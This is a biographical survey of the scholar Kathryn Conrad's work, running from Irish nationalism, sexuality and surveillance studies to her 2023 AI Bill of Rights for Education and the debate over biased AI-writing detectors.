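# Kathryn Conrad's career in Irish studies and critical AI scholarship

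## Education and early work on Irish nationalism, to 2004

Kathryn Conrad, also known as Katie, is a professor of English at the University of Kansas. She began in Irish literature and politics, and her first book, published in 2004, was about gender, sexuality and nationalism in Ireland. She later turned to surveillance and technology, and from late 2022 to generative AI. While schools and universities were working out what to do about ChatGPT, she proposed an AI bill of rights in education. *Institute Faculty*, a listing by the American Association of Colleges and Universities, includes AI ethics and critical AI literacy in her areas of expertise but still introduces her as a scholar of Northern Irish and Irish literature and culture. In her American Conference for Irish Studies profile, *Kathryn Conrad*, she says she has served as the organization's national secretary and as president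 of its Midwest branch.

Conrad received her doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 1996. Vicki Mahaffey advised her dissertation, "Stag/nation: Reproducing the Irish National Subject", according to the university's *Kathryn Anne Conrad* page. On her web page, *Kathryn Conrad*, she describes its topic as the meeting of nationality, sexuality and gender in the making of the Irish "subject", literary theorists' term for a person as formed by language and institutions. By her own account, she then spent a year as a full-time lecturer at Pennsylvania, where her courses included "Irish Literature" and "Desire and Empire", and joined Kansas as an assistant professor in the autumn of 1997. Her early articles covered James Joyce and contemporary Irish feminist and lesbian writing. She also wrote an article with Julie Crawford on "queer-positive pedagogy".

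Readers need some Irish history to follow this work. Partition in 1921 divided the island into the mainly Catholic state that became the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, which stayed in the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland's unionists, mostly Protestant, want to keep the union with Britain, while its nationalists, mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. Article 41 of the Republic's 1937 constitution calls the family the fundamental unit of society and founds it on marriage. In Article 41.1, as the sociologist Linda Connolly (2015) notes, the state promises to "protect the Family". England and Wales legalised sex between men in 1967 and Scotland did so in 1980, according to the Human Dignity Trust's *Dudgeon v United Kingdom*. It remained a crime in Northern Ireland until 1982 and in the Republic until 1993.

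### Homosexuality as foreign

In *Queer Treasons* (2001), an article in *Cultural Studies*, Conrad asked why Irish nationalists had so often treated homosexuality as something from abroad. She argued that a nation is partly a story about a territory and a line of descent, which depends on heterosexual families to continue it. Homosexuality fits this story badly because it does not supply the next generation and because no border can keep out people who are already inside. The definition of homosexuality has also changed over time, which raises doubts about how fixed any other identity is, including Irishness. Conrad therefore expected nationalists to cast homosexuals as foreigners most insistently when they felt the nation's borders were under threat.

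Conrad developed her argument against Kieran Rose's pamphlet *Diverse Communities* (1994), a sympathetic history of the Irish gay rights movement. Rose credited the 1993 reform to "traditional Irish values" of fairness and tolerance that had grown out of the struggle against colonialism, and he blamed nationalist homophobia on British influence. Conrad thought this understated nationalism's own responsibility. In the late nineteenth century, the nationalist press had pursued homosexual scandals among British officials in Dublin, and one writer had called the matter a pollution "planted by foreign hands". British and Irish commentators used the same language of manliness and contamination about each other. A century later, in the early years of AIDS, Irish right-wing groups such as Family Solidarity condemned gay people as carriers, while much of the public denied that the disease had reached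 Ireland.

Her main historical case is Roger Casement, a British diplomat and humanitarian who tried to bring German weapons to the Irish rebels of Easter 1916. The British captured him in Kerry, tried him for treason in London and hanged him that August. While supporters campaigned for a reprieve, his opponents circulated diaries that recorded his sexual encounters with men, although these had no bearing on the charge. Conrad leaves aside the long dispute over whether the diaries were genuine and examines how each side used them. To the British, Casement's secret dealings with Germany and his secret sexual life were evidence of the same abnormality. Irish nationalists who wanted a martyr had to deny the sexual life, and many insisted that the diaries were forgeries. Neither side accepted that a man could be both a sound patriot and a homosexual.

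W. B. Yeats accepted the forgery theory in 1936 and wrote two angry poems about it. Conrad compares them with his ballad on Charles Stewart Parnell, the nationalist leader whose affair with a married woman split his party. The ballad sets Parnell's love of a woman beside his love of country, as if one confirmed the other. In the Casement poems, love for a man appears only as an accusation from which a patriot must be cleared. The contrast is significant, though it partly reflects Yeats's belief that the affair was real and the diaries were fake.

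Her reading of Casement's barrister, Serjeant Sullivan, is less convincing because it relies heavily on a missing pronoun in a memoir published 36 years after the trial. Sullivan wrote that men of Casement's type were addicted to "lamentable practices" and that Casement had the "further affliction" of a craving to record erotica. Conrad argues that if the practices were purely sexual, Sullivan would have written of a craving to record *them*, so they may include Irish rebellion.

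The article's other case, still going on as she wrote, was New York's St Patrick's Day parade. Its organiser, the Ancient Order of Hibernians, had refused since 1990 to let the Irish Lesbian and Gay Organization march. Conrad argued that people in Ireland can claim to be Irish because they live there, whereas Irish Americans have only ancestry and so need an "airtight narrative of descent". Admitting the group would mean conceding that there had always been gay people among the emigrants, the priests and nuns, and the Hibernians themselves. Rose had contrasted New York's hostility with the tolerance of the Irish at home. Conrad replied that tolerance was easier at that distance, since the New York dispute didn't threaten anyone's Irishness in Dublin. She also distinguished inclusion from containment. Anne Maguire, a co-founder of the excluded group, had complained that the mayor's answer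 amounted to "you have your day in June", meaning the Gay Pride parade.

Conrad credited the 1993 reform less to traditional values than to European law and an economic boom, which together made open borders look like a benefit. She expected the improvement to last as long as people saw open borders that way. In Northern Ireland, where nationality was in dispute and the economy was weaker, she thought gay people still had little space in politics.

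### The family cell and the informer

*Locked in the Family Cell* (2004) extended this reasoning from homosexuality to the family as a whole. The University of Wisconsin Press described it as the first sustained, interdisciplinary book on gender, sexuality, nationalism and the public and private spheres in Ireland. The publisher quoted praise from the historian Nancy Curtin, who had earlier co-edited a collection containing one of Conrad's essays.

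The family cell is Conrad's term for the heterosexual family treated as the closed basic unit of the nation. Breda Gray (2006), reviewing the book for *Feminist Review*, traces the phrase to the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault described a family organised along two lines, husband to wife and parents to children, as the form through which eighteenth-century Europe managed sexuality. Conrad adds further meanings. A biological cell is the smallest living unit of a body, a prison cell holds people in, and a paramilitary cell is a small group whose members keep its secrets. All of these are closed off and regulate themselves in some way. Members of a family cell protect it by hiding or expelling whatever might disrupt it. According to Gray, Conrad found this pattern in Irish families that concealed their members' transgressions from outside authorities.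 This kept the family looking stable, which benefited the state and capitalism. Those who do not fit the model suffer most, but Conrad regards those who do as trapped too.

Conrad did not think the family cell was unique to Ireland. In Gray's summary, the Irish version owed its strength to both Christianity and British rule. British writers had pictured Ireland as a maiden, Hibernia, who would be rescued and restored to order by marrying John Bull. Irish nationalists kept this image of a household but put an Irishman at its head. Conrad also accepted that a family could be a place of resistance, where colonised people looked after themselves. This complicates the image of the family as a prison, since a closed household can also keep colonisers out.

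"Informing" is her other main concept, and it too has several meanings: to pass on knowledge, to influence something, and to give evidence against one's own side, which in Ireland makes a person a traitor. Conrad argues that informers can exist only where there is a firm line between private and public. If people could talk openly about what happens in families, there would be no secret to betray. The charge of disloyalty therefore helps to maintain that line. She argues that informers who expose the family cell's inner workings offer the best hope of a freer public life.

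The first of the book's three chapters follows homosexuality in Irish politics from Casement's trial through the campaigns for law reform to the New York parade. The second covers abortion on both sides of the border. The Republic added a ban to its constitution in 1983. Within a decade, a teenage girl had died after giving birth alone at a shrine to the Virgin Mary, and the country had argued over whether a suicidal fourteen-year-old rape victim could travel to England for an abortion. Britain's abortion law did not cover Northern Ireland, where unionist and nationalist politicians, who agreed on little else, both opposed extending it.

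In the last chapter, Conrad argues that the habit of describing Northern Ireland as "two communities" both rests on the family cell and reinforces it. Each community becomes a closed unit with its own loyalties, and both the state and its armed opponents try to control what passes between private and public life. Anyone whose politics do not begin from one community or the other has no position from which to speak. In every chapter, she reads fiction, poetry and film alongside the political events.

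### A freedom won on privacy

Conrad's account of how gay sex became legal shows how these ideas work together. In January 1976 police searched the Belfast home of Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man, and took letters and diaries. They questioned him about his sexual life for four and a half hours, according to the Council of Europe's *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom*, and when he got the papers back a year later they were covered in annotations. The authorities decided not to prosecute, but Dudgeon took a complaint to Strasbourg. According to the Council of Europe's *40th anniversary* page, the European Court of Human Rights held on 22 October 1981 that Northern Ireland's criminal law was an unjustified intrusion into his private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Northern Ireland changed its law the following year.

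David Norris then brought the same complaint against the Republic, which still had the Victorian statutes on its books. The court held that people put at risk by a law can challenge it before the authorities have applied it. The Human Dignity Trust's *Norris v Ireland* records that the court found Norris in "substantially the same position" as Dudgeon. The vote in October 1988 was eight to six, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) pointed out that the court had no power to enforce its ruling. The Republic took almost five more years to comply.

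Both men had to go outside national politics to win, as Conrad's theory would predict, because a nation that imagines itself as a set of families has no forum for their claims. They won on the ground of privacy, which in Irish political argument had belonged to the heterosexual family. The rulings gave gay men a private life that the state had to respect. But the right covered only what adults did in private, so a government could comply fully without giving gay men a place in a parade, a voice in politics as gay citizens or legal recognition as couples. In Conrad's view, the judgments thus freed gay men but largely depoliticized their freedom by making it a private matter. When the Republic finally changed its law in 1993, supporters presented a reform that Strasbourg had required as a nationalist achievement, the removal of a shameful British imperial statute.

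The privacy argument was limited partly because the applicants could rely only on rights in the Convention. The argument did not stop campaigners from making public demands later.

### Criticism and later changes in the law

A reviewer in 2005 thought Conrad strongest on how ideas of nation, gender and privacy limit what people can do in politics, even people who reject the family model. The reviewer objected that Conrad relied on secondary sources where the originals were easy to get, such as the printed debates of the Northern Ireland Assembly. This may have caused a number of minor errors, though they did not undermine the thesis. The book's omissions are more serious. It leaves out the fights about contraception, the divorce referendums of 1986 and 1995, the abuse scandals in the Catholic Church, the rise in women's employment and the election in 1990 of Mary Robinson, an outspoken feminist,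 as president. Several of these loosened the family's hold from within, and a theory that treats the family as a sealed cell needs to explain them.

The reviewer also disliked the recurring phrase "women and queers", because "queer" at least suggests a political position, whereas many women in Northern Ireland were central to conservative religious activism. Finally, the book ended without a conclusion or a clear alternative, and it did not confront state-sanctioned marriage, which is hard to excuse in a study of a constitution that founds the family on marriage.

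Conrad offered a partial alternative in *Queering Community* (2006), an essay on Northern Ireland. She argued that the "two communities" model had helped to erase the public sphere, the shared space for political argument, and that it reduced at least four distinct publics to two. She saw a better model in the region's queer activists, because they addressed a public that included everyone. The idea persists in *Queer Lives during Conflict in Northern Ireland* (2024), an article drawing on published interviews, plays and films, which also concludes that the two identities depend on excluding queer people.

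The law has since changed a great deal. In May 2015 voters in the Republic approved same-sex marriage by 62.07 per cent, on a turnout of 60.52 per cent. *Unfinished Business* (Ryan, 2018) describes how the result added a new clause to Article 41 itself. The boom to which Conrad had tied the earlier reform had collapsed in 2008, so Rose's more hopeful view of Irish opinion looks better now than in 2001. The Republic repealed its constitutional ban on abortion in 2018. In Northern Ireland the change again came from outside. In 2019, while the regional assembly was not sitting, the Westminster parliament legislated to decriminalise abortion and allow same-sex marriage, which began in 2020. The Republic's constitutional concept of the family has been harder to change. In March 2024 voters rejected, by about two to one, an amendment that would have extended it beyond marriage to other "durable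 relationships".

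## Surveillance, technology and university posts, 2005 to 2024

On her web page, Conrad lists surveillance, space, technology and visual culture as her interests after *Locked in the Family Cell*, her book about what families and nations hide. She also kept writing about Ireland. In 2008 she published an essay on women's laments in nationalist literature, and in 2012 she published another, with Mark Osteen, on Joyce's story "Araby".

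The change began with "Widening the Frame" (2007), an essay on the politics of photographing Northern Ireland's murals. Republicans and loyalists, the more militant wings of nationalism and unionism, paint flags, gunmen and martyrs on the end walls of terraced houses, partly to show whose district it is. Photographs of these walls have become a stock illustration of the "two communities" model that Conrad had criticised in her book. A photographer can leave out the shops, traffic and residents around a mural, and a viewer who has never been to Belfast may take the mural to represent the whole street. Her work on surveillance repeatedly deals with a similar problem, in which someone sees part of a scene and assumes the rest.

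### Cameras and their operators

In 2009 Conrad published two pieces in surveillance studies, which examines how institutions watch, record and sort people, and with what effects. One, *‘Nothing to Hide … Nothing to Fear’*, was a chapter in a handbook of queer theory. Its title comes from a slogan that John Major, the British prime minister for most of the 1990s, used to dismiss worries about the spread of cameras.

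Conrad complained that surveillance studies had neglected two subjects, Northern Ireland and sex. She found the neglect of Northern Ireland ironic because the authorities watched the region so closely. She blamed it partly on a lack of official figures and partly on British academics' habit of treating Northern Ireland as a special case. Surveillance continued after the 1998 peace agreement, and military technologies were put to new uses in the region's growing economy.

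Many surveillance scholars started from Foucault's account of the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking and so behave as if one always is. Critics objected that this did not describe modern Britain, where most people had stopped noticing the cameras. Conrad replied that it might still describe people with more to fear from exposure, including many gay people. She also argued that people who feel pressure to look normal are less likely to object to being watched, which makes it harder for anyone to challenge surveillance.

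Her best evidence came from Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong, two criminologists who had studied British camera operators at work in the 1990s. The operators had far more footage than they could watch closely, so they relied on what they already believed about who commits crimes and where. They disproportionately singled out young men, particularly those who were black or dressed in the style of a subculture. They also noticed people who seemed to wander, apparently assuming that respectable people walk straight to their destination. Conrad connected this with the word "queer", which can describe a path that is not straight. A man looking for another man may linger, turn back or try to catch someone's eye, and he will attract attention even if he does nothing illegal.

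Once camera operators start watching someone, they want to know how the story ends. They see only part of it, and Conrad argued that they fill in the rest from earlier experience and assumptions. They seldom used the cameras to protect anyone. Norris and Armstrong found that operators who saw men being violent towards women in public did not get police sent to the scene, though Benjamin Goold later found that operators used cameras protectively somewhat more often.

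The chapter's evidence from Northern Ireland is thinner. The police told gay activist groups that they had run 59 surveillance operations against public sex in 2005–06. A significant share targeted homosexual activity, and in several places all of them did. These figures alone cannot prove bias, because nobody knows how much public sex of each kind there was. In Coleraine, police arrested ten to twelve men in public toilets after graffiti prompted them to watch the site. Newspapers reported that officers had used cameras, but an inspector indicated to Conrad that they had not. She regarded the press as a surveillance technology too, because it exposes people and spreads the fears that justify more surveillance.

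### The body as data

Conrad's other 2009 piece, "Surveillance, Gender, and the Virtual Body in the Information Age", is about what happens when information about a body goes into a database. It appeared in the journal *Surveillance & Society*. The same issue included an editorial by Ball, Green and colleagues (2009), *Surveillance studies needs gender and sexuality*, whose title echoes one of the complaints in her chapter.

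A virtual body, in this sense, is the record that a system keeps of a person, which might include fingerprints, a face scan, a sex marker and a history of journeys or purchases. In her chapter, Conrad followed the philosopher Irma van der Ploeg in treating this record as central to personhood. She added that camera footage also creates a virtual body, because watchers turn the footage into a story about the person. A border guard or benefits office often acts on the record before dealing with the person, and someone who does not match it may have to explain why.

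A record also depends on categories, and each category has a norm. The gender researcher Nicole Shephard draws on Conrad's article in her essay *5 reasons why surveillance is a feminist issue* (2016). She explains that statistical categories place people by how close they are to an average, and she thinks the unspoken standard is a white, heterosexual man who is not transgender. Her example is the airport body scanner, which causes disproportionate trouble for disabled people, religious minorities and people whose bodies do not fit the expected male or female form. In *Gender stereotypes and discrimination in the surveillance society* (2019), the legal scholar Luca Giacomelli considers the effect clearest for someone who has changed gender, because their records look contradictory and the system treats the change as an error in the data.

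Conrad's central claim, in a passage that Shephard quotes, is that "predictive models fed by surveillance data necessarily reproduce past patterns". A predictive model uses regularities in old records to estimate what people will do next, so if the records reflect prejudice, the estimates will too.

Suppose, for example, that a city has two groups of a thousand men, and that fifty men in each group commit a minor offence in a given year. Camera operators watch the first group much more closely, so they catch twenty of its offenders but only five from the second group. A model trained on those arrests would rate the first group as four times as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate. If the police then use the ratings to decide where to put more cameras, they will catch even more men from the first group the following year. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced that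 year, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the forecast.

"Necessarily" is too strong for this kind of error. Police could watch some places at random and so learn about people they usually ignore. Analysts can also adjust for the closer surveillance of one group if they know how much more closely it was watched, but they can rarely learn that from arrest records.

Conrad's argument is harder to rebut when people do something new. She wrote that predictive models cannot properly account for randomness, "noise", mutation, parody or disruption until these form a pattern of their own. Parody matters here because queer theorists such as Judith Butler had argued that drag exposes ordinary masculinity and femininity as performances too. A man who goes out in drag once is an outlier in a model. If thousands of men do it every weekend, the model can learn a new category, but that category will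 have its own norm and outliers. Prediction therefore favours people who keep behaving as people like them have before. Any forecast made from past behaviour has this limit, which does most harm when an institution treats the forecast as a reason to suspect someone.

A paper on big data and sexual surveillance from the Association for Progressive Communications later cited the article. Conrad addressed the collection of personal data again in the student privacy provisions of her AI bill of rights for education.

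### Technology in Irish literature

Conrad says that chatbots were already part of her classes in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release. Most chatbots then matched a user's words to prepared replies and could not write a passable student essay.

Her research went back to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. With Cóilín Parsons and Julie McCormick Weng, she edited *Science, Technology, and Irish Modernism* (2019), a collection of fifteen essays. Modernism is the experimental literature and art of roughly the 1890s to the 1940s, and its Irish writers include Joyce, Yeats and Samuel Beckett. According to Georgetown University's *Cóilín Parsons Edits New Collection, ‘Science, Technology, and Irish Modernism’*, the book is meant to show that these writers were more interested in science and technology than critics had noticed, and that this interest connects authors whom literary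 historians usually place in separate periods.

The editors argued against a familiar picture of Irish writers as hostile to the machine age. Much of it comes from Yeats, who wanted Irish art to turn away from material life. *Review of Science, Technology, and Irish Modernism* (Greaney, 2022) explains that the editors thought critics had overemphasised this, since Yeats had a lifelong interest in how science arrives at knowledge. Irish suspicion of science also had a political cause, because much Irish scientific and technical work served the British Empire. After independence, however, science and technology became one of the main ways Ireland could modernise.

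Weng's chapter discusses the critic John Eglinton, who objected when Yeats and others expected Irish writers to take up patriotic themes, and suggested technology as a subject instead. Weng argues that Eglinton hoped machines would connect people whom ideology divided. In another chapter, Andrew Kalaidjian compares the novelist Flann O'Brien with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and argues that both men's interest in uncertainty ran counter to the cultural uniformity of Ireland after independence. A history of Irish writing centred entirely on the Easter Rising would miss these ideas. Conrad had objected to the "two communities" model for a similar reason.

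In her own chapter, "Infernal Machines", Conrad considers weapons and communications media together in the work of Joyce and Tom Greer. "Infernal machine" was a Victorian name for a bomb. In Greer's novel *A Modern Daedalus* (1885), an Irishman invents a pair of wings, and Irish rebels eventually use them to bomb British forces. Greer's inventor is an early example of someone who cannot control how others use his machine. The chapter brings Conrad's earlier interest in political violence into the history of technology.

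Greaney welcomed the collection for looking beyond colonial history without ignoring it, and for offering new ways to organise the field. He was less sure about its boundaries. Simon During's chapter on Elizabeth Bowen places her entirely in an English setting, and Chris Ackerley's, on Beckett's indifference to the great scientific discoveries of his time, has little to do with Ireland. The editors did not explain what makes such work part of Irish modernism, apart from the writers' biographies. Greaney treated this as a useful provocation, but it is a gap in a book that proposes to redefine the field.

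Conrad continued to work on the subject. In her American Conference for Irish Studies profile, she describes her current field as Irish culture, science and technology studies. The profile also lists a contribution to *Technology in Irish Literature and Culture*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2023.

### Posts at Kansas

The author note for the 2019 collection describes Conrad as an associate professor and chair of the English department. By early 2021 she was a full professor and still chair.

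In January 2021 the Kansas Board of Regents, which governs the state's public universities, adopted a temporary policy in response to the pandemic's financial strain. It allowed the universities to suspend or dismiss employees, including tenured professors, without formally declaring a financial emergency. The usual procedure involved faculty in such decisions. Leaders of the other state universities said they would not use the new powers, but the University of Kansas's chancellor, Douglas Girod, did not rule out using them.

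Conrad signed a public letter of protest as professor and chair of English, with many colleagues from across the university. The signatories called on Girod to refuse the powers and to recommit to the existing rules on tenure, dismissal and financial openness. They pointed out that the university's money problems predated the pandemic, and argued that professors could not take a real part in planning unless they saw the budget. They also warned that, because of the policy, Kansas could lose its membership of the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, and find it harder to recruit staff and win research money.

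In 2023–24 Conrad was interim director of the University of Kansas's Gunn Center for the Study of Science Fiction. By then she was also writing about generative AI.

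## The turn to generative AI and the Education Blueprint, 2022 to 2024

Conrad began experimenting with generative AI in the autumn of 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. She explained in "AI is an elephant in the classroom," a 2023 interview on the University of Kansas podcast *When Experts Attack!*, that she had taught with earlier chatbots and wanted to find out what the new ones could do.

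Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other media from patterns learned in large datasets. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are generative AI systems trained to predict text. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model's many numerical settings to improve its predictions. In *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, a guide for university teachers, Goodlad and Stoerger (2023) stress that these models produce plausible text that is not guaranteed to be true. Conrad uses the term "generative AI" reluctantly. She agrees with the linguist Emily Bender that "synthetic media machines" would be a better name.

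Conrad uses "critical AI literacy" to mean understanding how AI systems work, their limits, their uses and their social and environmental harms. It does not require anyone to use them. The source she cites for the phrase is Maha Bali of the American University in Cairo, one of several educators with whom she discussed AI online. Bali and Anna Mills, a writing teacher in California, later commented on the first draft of Conrad's bill of rights.

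By the spring of 2023 Conrad was also writing *Pandora's Bot*, a free newsletter about technology and culture. Reletter lists ten issues in about three years. In one post she used screenshots to show AI companies apparently trying to patch their copyright problems. In another she responded to OpenAI's promotion of its GPT-4o model as a tutor.

In a post of 4 May 2023, "Data, Text, Image", Conrad objected to calling creative work "data", which she called "deliberately alienating reductionism". As she told the podcast, people hear "data" and think of medical records, but the datasets behind generative AI also contain poems and pictures from Instagram, which developers had often taken without asking. The word makes a poem sound like raw material, and this may affect whether a teacher thinks twice before telling students to paste their stories into a chatbot. It will not decide a copyright case,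 which depends on what a company copied and whether the law allows it. Conrad soon made the concern about students' work into one of her student rights.

### Starting from the White House Blueprint

The White House Blueprint, published by the US Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2022, sets out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should be protected from abusive data practices and have a say in how their data is used. They should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects them. They should also be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix problems. In an *Education Week* article explaining the document to teachers, Klein (2022) mentioned school uses of AI such as flagging pupils at risk of failing and grading essays. ChatGPT was released five weeks after the article,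 and the principles are less suited to text generators than to software that makes decisions about people.

Conrad came across the document in the spring of 2023 and liked it until she clicked through to a page of disclaimers. The principles were not law, and the government reserved exceptions for matters such as national security. She was also disappointed that Congress had bought ChatGPT licences and that the White House had invited large technology companies to discuss how to regulate themselves, which she called regulatory capture. She wanted the five principles made law and enforced.

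Conrad's *A Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for Education* (2023) went online that July and appeared in the journal *Critical AI* the following April. In eCampus News' *Author outlines a 'Bill of Rights' for AI in education*, Conrad said the editors released it early to help people already arguing about AI in education. She credited teachers at a June 2023 summit in Kansas with sharpening her thinking.

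Conrad conceded that students could now produce passable essays with little effort, but she thought the press was obsessed with cheating. She was more concerned that companies had designed the tools without consulting teachers, and had treated education as a market and students as a source of free training data. Teachers, still recovering from the pandemic, had to rework their courses with little help. She argued that they would always be reacting to the latest product unless they agreed on principles first. She hoped for systems trained on ethically obtained data and designed with teachers, students and their communities, and did not want to ban language models.

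To show how much was at stake, Conrad said that the European Union's proposed AI Act put systems for assessing students in its highest category of risk. The Act actually classes them as "high risk", one step below the practices it bans. But it imposes legal duties on such systems, which the White House Blueprint could not do.

### Eleven rights

The first of the five rights for educators is a say in buying and introducing AI systems. Teachers with relevant expertise should be able to question vendors before their institution adopts a product, and students should be able to advise on any compulsory use. Conrad recalled that Kansas had consulted its faculty about teaching software when she first arrived, and she wanted to return to that practice. She knew that many schoolteachers had no such say. The second right is for teachers to have input on policies, either directly or through a representative.

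The third right is to professional development. Conrad considers critical AI literacy essential, but she argues that institutions must support the training rather than simply add it to teachers' workloads. The fourth right, autonomy, lets teachers decide whether and how to use AI in their courses, provided they respect students' rights. Nobody should pressure them to adopt a system or penalise them for refusing. Conrad leaves the decision to teachers because the best choice varies between fields, and even between one teacher's classes. The fifth right protects educators from any system that infringes their existing legal rights.

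The Education Blueprint lists six rights for students, beginning with clear guidance on which tools they may use for each assignment. Conrad had found that students disagreed about whether AI was allowed when there was no policy. Even familiar software had become confusing. She used to recommend the writing assistant Grammarly, until it added a generative feature. The second right is to ask questions without fear of reprisal. Some students had told her that they were afraid to ask in case it made them look guilty. She thought this was hardest on students who could lose a scholarship.

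The third right, privacy and creative control, lets students opt out of assignments that might expose their creative work to surveillance or unpaid use. Conrad answered the objection that students give away their data all the time by saying that even if burglars had robbed her students' apartments, she would not assign them to leave their doors open. She also borrowed a term from surveillance studies, the subject of her 2009 articles, to call generative AI a "leaky container", because what people put into it sometimes comes out almost unchanged.

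Students should also be able to appeal a false accusation of misusing AI, know when an automated process is assessing their work, and insist that a human assess it instead. The sixth right repeats the protection of existing legal rights.

### A student accused by a detector

Suppose a first-year student who grew up speaking Korean hands in an essay she wrote herself. An AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, gives it a score of 90 per cent, and her lecturer charges her with misconduct.

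If the university followed the Education Blueprint, the lecturer would already have told her that software would screen her essay and whether she could use a grammar checker. She could have asked about either without arousing suspicion. After the charge, the lecturer would have to invite her to talk and let her show her work, such as notes and drafts. The university would have to meet the same standard of evidence as in any other misconduct case, and a person would make the decision.

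The score should not settle the matter, because a detector can also flag innocent students. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 900 will flag 98 essays, including 18 by innocent students. If it wrongly flags 20 per cent instead, it will flag 180 innocent students and the same 80 guilty ones.

Conrad's wording gives the right of appeal to students who are "falsely accused", but nobody can know whether an accusation is false until someone has heard the appeal, so in practice the right has to cover every accused student. Inviting students to show their work also helps those who keep drafts more than those who don't.

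Conrad was especially worried about students like this one because of a Stanford study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of these essays, and at least one flagged 89. The detectors made few mistakes with the American essays.

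Many detectors of the time measured how easily a language model could predict each word, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictable prose. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate at which detectors mistook them for AI writing fell to about 12 per cent. The samples were small, and the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as first language, but the result with the enriched essays supports the vocabulary explanation.

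Later tests found that detectors can avoid this bias. Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, the organisation that runs TOEFL, reported in 2024 that detectors they had trained on essays from a graduate admissions test were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector they tried almost never wrongly flagged longer passages as AI-written, while an open-source one did far worse. Conrad's 2023 remark that detection software "isn't even terribly good" is out of date for the best products. The case for a hearing is still sound, because even a rare error will affect many students when universities screen millions of essays.

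### Opting out and enforcement

Conrad made teachers' autonomy conditional on respect for student rights, so a student's right to opt out takes priority when the two conflict. If a writing teacher asks the class to revise their poems with a commercial chatbot, a student can refuse, and the teacher will have to find another exercise. Finding one is harder in a data science course where the assignment is meant to teach students to use the tool. Running a model on the university's own computers, without keeping what students type, would remove most of the privacy objection. A student who objected to AI's energy use would then have no written right to refuse, although on the podcast Conrad seemed to favour opt-outs more generally.

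Students who want to use AI in a course that forbids it get less attention. They have only the right to ask why. For most students that seems reasonable, since the teacher is responsible for what they learn. But a disabled student who depends on a generative tool would have to rely on disability law, where the clause protecting existing legal rights might matter.

Enforcement is the scheme's main weakness. Conrad called the rights she proposed a foundation for policies and the beginning of a conversation, and she did not name a body to enforce them. A university could write the right of appeal into its misconduct rules fairly easily, and a faculty senate or union could negotiate over purchasing. The privacy right overlaps with FERPA, the federal law on student records, but students cannot sue under FERPA and depend on the Department of Education to enforce it. The remaining rights are meant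 to restrain administrators but would rely on those administrators' goodwill.

The White House Blueprint never had legal force, and after the change of administration in January 2025 it moved to the archived Biden White House website.

### Conrad's views on chatbots in 2023

On the podcast, recorded in October 2023, Conrad also said she thought OpenAI was hoping to build artificial general intelligence, a system with broad, human-like abilities, but she found it unclear how chatbots related to that "dreamed-up future". The connection has since become much easier to see, although the abilities of newer systems do not show that they are sentient. As of late 2026, general-purpose language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

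In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to do what people intend. Conrad used a form of the word while describing how workers adjust a model's answers, then called it "very charged" and said she would stop using it. She explained that these workers make the output look like what users expect, and that this is one way bias enters. Her point was that someone has to decide what counts as a good answer, and that "alignment" can make this decision sound purely technical.

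She was more definite about chatbots that call themselves "I". She argued that companies could have chosen another interface but picked one that encourages people to imagine a mind behind the text. Researchers call this tendency the ELIZA effect, after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. The 2025 version of the guide started by Goodlad and Stoerger connects human-like chatbots with reports of delusions among users and with a wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and a chatbot's design is only one possible cause of such harm.

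Conrad still called the technology "obviously awesome". She hoped universities would help build alternatives, because they have computer scientists, philosophers and anthropologists who could work together. These systems would use ethically obtained data and not depend on the big companies' models. She was also thinking of the low-paid workers who filter violent material out of AI systems, some of whom develop post-traumatic stress disorder. She admitted that her idea might be "pie in the sky". Training a large model costs far more than most universities can afford, so smaller systems for particular subjects are more realistic.

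She opposed blanket policies, including the outright bans that some schools had adopted, and asked instead for "blanket guidance and protections". Under her list of rights, the protections apply everywhere, but each teacher decides how much AI to use.

### Work with Lauren Goodlad

Conrad's closest collaborator on these questions was Lauren Goodlad, an English professor at Rutgers University who edits *Critical AI*. On 6 October 2023 they held an online symposium, "Critical AI Literacy in a Time of Chatbots", for educators, writers and the general public. The programme from Critical AI @ Rutgers lists panels on what critical AI literacy is and how to teach it, with Bali and Mills as moderators. Conrad spoke in the closing session with Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Rutgers promoted the event by calling Conrad's blueprint a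 "must-read blog post".

In February 2024 the two published a short article, *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, for NORRAG, an education policy network in Geneva (Goodlad and Conrad, 2024). They argued that everyone needs broad knowledge of what AI does, how it works and who profits from it, and that this does not require learning to code. They doubted that the technology industry would supply suitable teaching materials. In their view, whether students should use a chatbot depends on what a course is meant to teach. A coding assistant may do little harm in an advanced computing course but could be "devastating" in one that teaches the basics. Schools still teach arithmetic although calculators exist, and they argued that students should likewise learn to organise an argument and support it with evidence.

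They also warned that chatbots reproduce the most common patterns in their training data and so make students' ideas more alike. Image generators, for example, often gave stereotyped or absurd results for prompts about Africa, because their datasets contained too little suitable material. They were suspicious of claims that generative AI would help disabled students, since they saw no evidence that disabled people had led its introduction.

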